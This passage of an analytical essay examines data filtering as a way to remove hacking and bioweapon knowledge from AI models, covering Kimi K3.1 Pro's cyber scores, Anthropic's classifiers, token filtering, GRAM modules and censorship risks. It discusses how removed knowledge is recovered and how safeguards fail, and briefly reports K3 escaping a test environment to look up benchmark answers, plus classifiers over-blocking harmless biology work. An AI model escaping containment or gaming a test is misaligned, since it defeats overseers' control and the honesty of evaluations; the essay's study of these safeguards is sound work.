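So removing the hacking material eliminated about a sixth of the gain, and the released model kept the rest. The removal also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The lost fraction is larger on a scale that accounts for how hard it is to improve a score already near 100%. If we measure skill by the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of tasks solved, the model lost about 27% of the gain, so it kept most of the gain on either scale.

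The last column of the table is a guess, but all four percentages match scores on a 21-task test after rounding. If the test did have 21 tasks, the filtered build solved two fewer than the unfiltered one. If the builds differed on only those two tasks, equally skilled builds would show a two-task gap in one direction or the other half the time, so the measured effect could easily be chance. The test might instead have 42 tasks or a larger multiple of 21, and the same percentage gap would be much stronger evidence with a few hundred tasks.

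Moonshot told reporters it made the cuts to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). It also argued that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. By Moonshot's own figures, the uncut build would have done better on this test than DeepSeek's open-weight model, and the released one does slightly worse. That meets a modest goal, but the released model can still hack and is far better at it than K3.

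### Where the remaining skill could have come from

Moonshot had traced the skill to two kinds of training material, but most of the skill remained after both were removed. Either the filtering missed a lot of that material, or the skill has other sources.

Some hacking knowledge probably got past the filter. K3.1 Pro started from K3, and Moonshot apparently did not retrain K3 from scratch, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking would have stayed in the weights. Security knowledge is also scattered through ordinary writing about software. A programmer's note on why an update was needed may describe the flaw it fixes, and a filter that removed all such notes would also remove a lot of ordinary programming knowledge.

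General programming skill may also transfer to hacking, since repairing a flaw and exploiting it require much the same understanding of how a program misbehaves. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's internal test of long programming jobs, compared with 55.95% for K3. This improvement is much smaller than the rise from 33.3% to 81.0% in hacking, but it may still help explain it, because small gains in reliability can add up when one mistake ruins an attempt. If a task takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish it 35% of the time, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish it 82% of the time.

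The model may also have worked out much of what it needed during the test. An agent given the source code and a hint can read how the program works, try something, look at the result and try again. This makes Moonshot's test closer to an open-book test than a closed-book one, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did well on open-book questions about biology they had never learned. If the agent could also reach the internet, it might have looked up the flaws, which were already public. AsiaOne describes the environment as controlled, but Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

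All three explanations could be partly true, and the published numbers can't separate them. Moonshot reported one test, under one set of conditions, for a build with all of the cuts and a build with none. Asking both builds closed-book questions about security would show how much knowledge the cuts had missed. If Moonshot trained a third build with fewer general programming tasks, a large drop in its hacking score would point to transfer. If the gap between the first two builds grew when the agents had no hint, no source code or only one attempt, that would suggest the filtered build had been making up for missing knowledge during the test.

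### Why hacking may be harder to remove than biology

An agent attacking a program can tell almost immediately whether a step worked, so it can change one thing and try again hundreds of times in an afternoon. A biologist may have to wait days to find out whether a step worked.

Feedback matters because it lets an agent replace knowledge with trial and error. In the earlier example of a procedure with twenty details, a model that could infer each with 90% reliability got all twenty right only about 12% of the time. Now suppose that it can check each detail immediately and has up to three independent tries at it. The chance of getting any one detail right rises to 99.9%, and the chance of getting all twenty right rises to

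$$\left(1 - 0.1^3\right)^{20} \approx 0.98.$$

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that misunderstands something may make the same mistake three times. Still, the calculation shows why filtering might be much less effective in a field where a computer can check each step. Automatic checking also helps during training, because developers can use it to score practice tasks. Reinforcement learning on ordinary programming may therefore teach a model the habits of testing and correcting its work that hacking requires.

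Wallace and colleagues found a similar contrast with gpt-oss, which browsing had helped a lot in biology but hardly helped in hacking tests. The model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. This was partly because the researchers had blocked every site they could find with solutions to the challenges. But the model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with knowledge of security. It ran out of time, misused its tools, ignored hints, or gave up on a promising approach too early.

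Agents in general had those weaknesses in 2025, and they have improved a lot since. If these weaknesses held gpt-oss back, training a later model to persist through long programming tasks would also make it better at hacking, regardless of what its developer had removed from the data. This fits the pattern in Moonshot's scores, although the two companies used different models and tests.

The contrast between the two fields has limits. An attacker on a live network can't always see why an attempt failed, and repeated failures may alert the defenders. Some biology work is also done entirely on a computer, such as the DNA sequence tasks where code execution helped agents so much. So it may be more useful to distinguish tasks by how easily an agent can check its own work than by field.

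### What outside tests have found since

Moonshot published the weights as promised. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that they were available for download. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at a time.

One outside group has tested K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. In its benchmark, BB Arena, models act as agents and attack 100 simulated websites and online services. The agents get no source code or hints, and must prove that they completed four stages of an attack. The benchmark's operators also sell security exercises for AI training. In results updated on November 25, K3.1 Pro solved 12 of the 100, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, and Claude Opus 5, which ranked first, solved 22. K3.1 Pro never refused a task, so refusals did not lower its score.

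K3.1 Pro also scored below DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test. BB Arena's ranking can't show whether the filtering had any effect, because it includes neither K3 nor the uncut build of K3.1 Pro. The drop from 81% to 12% shows how much a score depends on the test. The two tests used different targets and scoring, and BB Arena's agents started with far less information.

A government assessment of K3 is another reason to treat Moonshot's figures with caution. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes for AI testing, reported that K3 scored 32% on a public test with 41 known flaws in a web browser component. That score included credit for partial progress. K3 never achieved full control, while the strongest models did on about half of the tasks. K3 passed a third of Moonshot's test, which also requires the agent to take control,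 so Moonshot's tasks were probably easier or its set-up more helpful. The institutes do not appear to have published a similar assessment of K3.1 Pro.

Other rankings differ on which open-weight model is best at hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. But GLM-5.3 solved only 8 of BB Arena's tasks, fewer than K3.1 Pro. Because results vary this much between tests, outsiders without access to the version trained on unfiltered data would find it hard to detect an effect as small as the one Moonshot measured.

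Anyone with enough computing power can now train K3.1 Pro on the kind of material Moonshot left out. This would cost far more than the tens of dollars Casper and colleagues estimated for retraining, because the model is so large. The version trained without filtering scored 90.5% on Moonshot's test, which gives a rough idea of what an attacker might gain, although someone who trained the model specifically for hacking could do better. Many attackers may not bother, since the released version already solves 81% of the tasks.

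## Why Anthropic chose not to rely on data filtering

OpenAI and Moonshot released the weights of their filtered models, so neither company could screen how people used them. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so it can choose between removing hazardous knowledge and monitoring for its use. It experimented with filtering in 2025, but by early 2026 had decided not to rely on filtering to prevent the misuse of chemistry and biology.

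### What a 33% reduction means

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair learned from unfiltered data, and the other from the same number of documents, all of which a small classifier had judged free of harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both models then answered multiple-choice questions from WMDP.

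For a medium-sized model, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a drop of 2.9 points, or about 9% of the original score. Anthropic reported a 33% reduction because a model that guesses would still get 25%, so only the part of the score above 25 suggests any knowledge:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33.$$

Subtracting chance is reasonable, but it makes the result less precise than it looks. Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the 33% has a standard error of between 5 and 6 points. The unfiltered model also scored only a little above chance, so filtering removed a third of a small amount. By the same formula, the strong filter that O'Brien and colleagues used removed 42% of their model's above-chance score on multiple-choice biology questions, and all of it when the model rated each answer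 separately.

The 33% figure comes from one setting of the filter, which did not significantly reduce any of the useful abilities the team tested, including ordinary chemistry and biology, general knowledge and code. A stricter setting would remove more documents, but the team found that filtering too aggressively mainly harmed abilities in chemistry and biology.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. The team first tested its classifiers on documents that Claude had written. The most accurate classifier, a large model with written instructions about what to flag, was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the team used it to double-check what the small classifier had flagged. The resulting filter slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions. Chen and colleagues suspected that real training documents differed too much from the ones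 Claude had written.

They left open how much of the lost knowledge someone could restore by retraining the model or by putting information in its prompt.

### Jerry Wei's explanation

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained publicly why the company had not adopted data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged its main attraction, that jailbreaking or stealing a model is much less useful if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. But when Anthropic removed only information directly related to these weapons, the effect on the models' capabilities was fairly small. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the results, but that broader filtering would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. Anthropic was not sure that the reduction in risk would justify the loss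 to science.

He also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering data relevant to such research, but did not think this gave enough protection. The company preferred its classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and blocking potentially harmful content. Anthropic can update the classifiers when someone finds a new jailbreak, whereas changing a filter means training a new model. Wei did not rule out filtering for subjects with few legitimate uses.

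Some of the harm to science comes from imprecise filters. If a beekeeping manual has one chapter on how thieves steal hives, a filter that discards the whole manual also discards its advice on feeding bees in winter. A more precise filter would keep that advice. But precision does not help when the same knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. Beekeepers and thieves both need to know how to keep bees calm when moving hives at night. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls this a deeper open problem, since some capabilities may be "so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly".

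A classifier can use more information than a data filter, including signs of what a user is trying to do. For example, someone who asks how to move a hive might also mention that it belongs to a neighbour. However, classifiers can also hinder science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because it had been blocking too much harmless work. It still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change illustrates Wei's point that classifiers are easy to adjust. It also weakens his argument about what filtering takes away from users, because those who already can't use the model for virology would lose less if virology were removed from it. They would still lose whatever that knowledge contributes to the model's answers in other fields.

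### A request for the evidence

Wei's explanation included no figures. A researcher who worked on the study by O'Brien and colleagues welcomed the explanation but wanted more evidence before drawing a conclusion. The researcher asked how sophisticated Anthropic's filters were, how much related knowledge the models had lost, and whether the tests involved agents or only textbook questions. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

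Another question was what Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with. In the earlier study, replacing removed documents with extra copies of general biology texts had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. That study's success seems to contradict Wei's account, probably because Anthropic was setting a higher standard. The researchers could count a small model as a success if it failed a closed-book test, while Wei wanted a much more capable model to be unhelpful even when it had tools.

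The researcher also proposed a way to reduce the harm to science. A developer could train one model on filtered data and release it to the general public, who would make up more than 99% of users. This model might cover biology up to about the first year of a doctorate. The developer would then train a copy further on the removed material and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists. Hazardous and useful knowledge would still be entangled, but fewer people would have access to it. The developer would have to run two models and decide whom to trust. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic listed abuse of exemptions for trusted users as one way an attacker might get help, though it considered this unlikely.

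### Is removal redundant if the provider watches the model?

One reader took Wei's point about tools further and concluded that filtering might be unnecessary even if it worked perfectly. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model without certain knowledge can still find it by searching, or read it in a prompt.
2. To prevent misuse, the provider must therefore train the model not to seek or use that knowledge, or monitor it and step in when it does.
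3. A safeguard that can do this would also stop a model from giving the same knowledge from memory.
4. So a provider with such a safeguard does not need to remove the knowledge.

The first step is well supported, because the filtered models did well on open-book tests. The second follows if the provider wants to prevent this kind of misuse completely. Both options it mentions exist in some form, since researchers have trained agents not to look for information on a chosen subject and providers already use classifiers. The third step is plausible, although a classifier might recognise a suspicious series of searches more easily than a short answer from memory.

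The conclusion holds only if the safeguard always works. Let $p$ be the chance that a harmful request gets past it, and suppose that an unfiltered model would then always help. With a filtered model, the attacker must also recover the missing knowledge, which succeeds with probability $q$. The chance of a harmful answer is then

$$p \quad\text{without removal, and}\quad p \times q \quad\text{with it.}$$

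Removal adds no protection if $p = 0$, because nothing gets past the safeguard, or if $q = 1$, because the removed knowledge can always be recovered. If a safeguard misses one request in 100 and recovery works half the time, removal cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, so $p$ is above zero. The better reason to doubt removal is that $q$ may be close to 1 for a strong agent, though nobody has published a measurement of it.

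A provider's safeguards also work only where the provider runs the model. A thief who copied the weights could run Claude without any classifiers, so $p$ would be 1 and the missing knowledge would be one of the few obstacles left. The thief could still retrain the model or connect it to a search engine. Anthropic considered theft unlikely in 2025, which makes this benefit less valuable to it but does not make removal redundant.

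The same is true of open-weight models, except that anyone can download them. The argument's second step fails for these models because the developer can't control what an agent looks up, but the first step still applies. Removal may be one of the few safeguards an open-weight developer can use, but it may still be too weak, as it seems to have been for hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Safeguards can also fail on the provider's own computers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the company could not easily find the problem later.

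Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written on the platforms during those months, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards, and 62 came from other use. So there is little sign of widespread misuse. Still, for 11 months $p$ was close to 1 for anyone who got a contractor's job, apart from the model's own refusals. If the models had never learned the hazardous knowledge, the mistaken setting could not have given anyone access to it.

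Removal can also help classifiers. Someone asked whether GRAM, a newer removal technique from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply was that it would, because if a user has to feed a model large amounts of virology, the provider can notice the material before the model produces any instructions. The model also has to process perhaps millions of extra tokens, which takes time and money.

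The expense alone would not stop a determined attacker, and it will probably fall as computing gets cheaper. The skill required may be a bigger obstacle, because novices are worse than experts at choosing papers for a model, but a strong agent may be able to choose the papers itself. Removing hazardous knowledge from a closed model therefore probably adds the most protection against novices who have no capable agent to find papers for them.

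### Filtering words instead of documents

Wei's objection about cost assumed fairly crude filters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a more precise filter that removes individual tokens. It could remove the sentences about stealing hives from the beekeeping manual and leave the rest.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of related biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. One version of the method, called loss masking, kept the marked tokens as input but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder, so the model never received them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

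To measure the effect, the researchers asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. If the filtered model used an amount $C$ and an unfiltered model matches it after using only $C'$, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}.$$

A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model learned only as much medicine as an unfiltered one would have with a thirtieth of the computing. The researchers also retrained the filtered models on medical text until they caught up with the unfiltered model. The last column of the table compares how much text this took with how much it took after RMU, an unlearning method. All figures are for the largest models.

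| Method | Slowdown on medical text | Text needed to recover, compared with RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | About 30 times | 1.5 times as much |
| Loss masking | – | 3 times as much |
| Replacing tokens | More than 7,000 times | 13 times as much |

The 7,000 figure probably exaggerates the practical difference. It measures how well a model predicts medical text, which the filter keeps it from training on, so Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models other tests. With either kind of token filtering, the models scored near chance on questions from two medical exams. They did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects. On health questions from the public, they were about a tenth as likely as an unfiltered model to answer correctly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

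Filtering whole documents also brought the exam scores close to chance, so its main disadvantage was discarding harmless text. When both methods removed the same amount of medical skill, token filtering did less damage to biology. This addresses part of Wei's objection, at least in models far smaller than Claude. Token filtering does not help with entangled knowledge, because the classifier must still either keep or remove a sentence that is useful for both harmful and harmless purposes.

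Another worry is that a filtered model might not recognise a dangerous question about a subject it knows nothing about. When the researchers trained their models to refuse health questions, those trained with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without becoming noticeably more reluctant to answer other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So a developer can combine token filtering with refusal training, although the filtered models had trouble telling one area of medicine from another.

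The models had no search tool in any of these tests. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that very capable models might learn a removed skill from a few examples found by searching. They think filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason about the subject at length in writing, and a classifier could scan that reasoning. This benefit depends on someone running a classifier, so it would not apply to an open-weight model.

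Rathi and Radford, like the researcher who replied to Wei, suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fuller one to trusted users. They found that a developer could add the removed material back fairly efficiently without training a new model from scratch, but they expect this to be expensive for an attacker. Both claims can be true only if the attacker has much less computing power or data than the developer. That may be true of a small group, but probably not of a government that has stolen the weights.

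### GRAM and the removable module

Running separate models for different users is expensive, especially if a developer wants to control access to several subjects independently. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) is meant to give similar control with a single model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, and describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

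The method adds a small group of artificial neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model for every dual-use subject. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the information entering the altered part of a layer, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $E_1$ is the general-purpose part, which is always on, and each of the other $E_i$ is the module for one subject. The developer sets $m_i$ to 1 to switch a module on and to 0 to switch it off.

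During training, text about virology always changes the virology module, but it changes the general weights only some of the time (with a 50% chance in the main experiment). Much of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, which a developer can delete, but some still reaches the general weights. Freezing the general weights more often would isolate the subject better, but then even trusted users would get a model that knows less about virology.

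Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and four special subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. One model with four modules that can be switched on or off has $2^4 = 16$ possible configurations. The researchers compared five of these with five separately filtered models. GRAM performed similarly to the filtered models on both the removed and the retained subjects, using a fifth of the training compute.

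GRAM removed knowledge more effectively than filtering when the researchers took away half of the labels that identified each text's subject. They measured this with a compute ratio, where 1 means that a model predicts text on a subject as well as a fully trained unfiltered model, and 0.5 means as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through training. On removed subjects, the ratio was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which had therefore achieved little. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text too. This could be useful in practice, because classifiers miss some documents. But the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier might keep missing the same kind of document.

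A simpler alternative is to train a model on filtered data, then use LoRA to add a small set of extra weights for each subject. This did nearly as well as GRAM when all the labels were present, but GRAM did better when labels were missing. GRAM also had the advantage that users could switch on several subjects at once without making the model worse.

Roland and colleagues also tested whether retraining would restore the removed subjects. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but they used only about half a million tokens, compared with the 300 million used by O'Brien and colleagues. They describe this as a test against a limited attacker and expect that retraining on more data would restore some of the knowledge.

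In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal set larger models further back, in terms of training, than smaller ones. However, Roland and colleagues note in their summary for Anthropic's research blog that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A future model could therefore be far behind its unfiltered equivalent and still know more virology than today's models. The tests also measured only how well the models predicted text, so they do not show what the models could do with their remaining knowledge.

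GRAM makes it cheaper to give different users different knowledge, but it does not change what a model can look up. Wei's objection about agents applies to GRAM as much as to ordinary filtering. The researchers did not test their models with search.

The switch could also be a weakness. If a provider kept the virology module on its servers for trusted users, a mistaken setting could turn it on for everyone else, much as a mistaken setting turned off the classifiers for Anthropic's contractors. A thief might also take the module with the rest of the weights. Deleting the module before an open-weight release would avoid both problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named this line of research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer in a July 2026 statement published by the company. GRAM has not been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be."

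### Removal as a tool of censorship

Any technique that keeps a model from learning about weapons could also keep it from learning about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to this risk. They consider data filtering the most fundamental form of control over a model, because the model cannot supply the missing information unless someone adds it through further training or the prompt. It is also the hardest to misuse, since it requires the money and expertise to train a model from scratch.

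According to press reports from 2024, Chinese companies use lists of forbidden keywords to remove politically "problematic" material from their training data. Censorship can also affect models whose developers did not intend it. Studies have found that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in it.

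Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, but they propose that developers disclose their data and methods, at least to independent auditors, and that governments prevent a few companies from dominating the market. They also consider the objection that their warning is exaggerated because a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban a model. But a ban is visible. Users who get a refusal also know that the model is withholding something, whereas a model that never learned about an event may just seem ignorant of it.

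Newer techniques could make this kind of censorship cheaper and more precise. A token filter could hide a dissident's name and leave the rest of a history book intact. With GRAM, a company could train one model and switch off its knowledge of a political subject only in the countries that demanded it. Auditors could look for such gaps by comparing models, but they would need to know which subjects to ask about.

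People could get around this censorship in the same ways an attacker could recover hazardous knowledge. A user could paste a banned article into the prompt, and an agent could look up the missing event online. But a government that controls the training data may also control search results, in which case the agent would find the same gaps.
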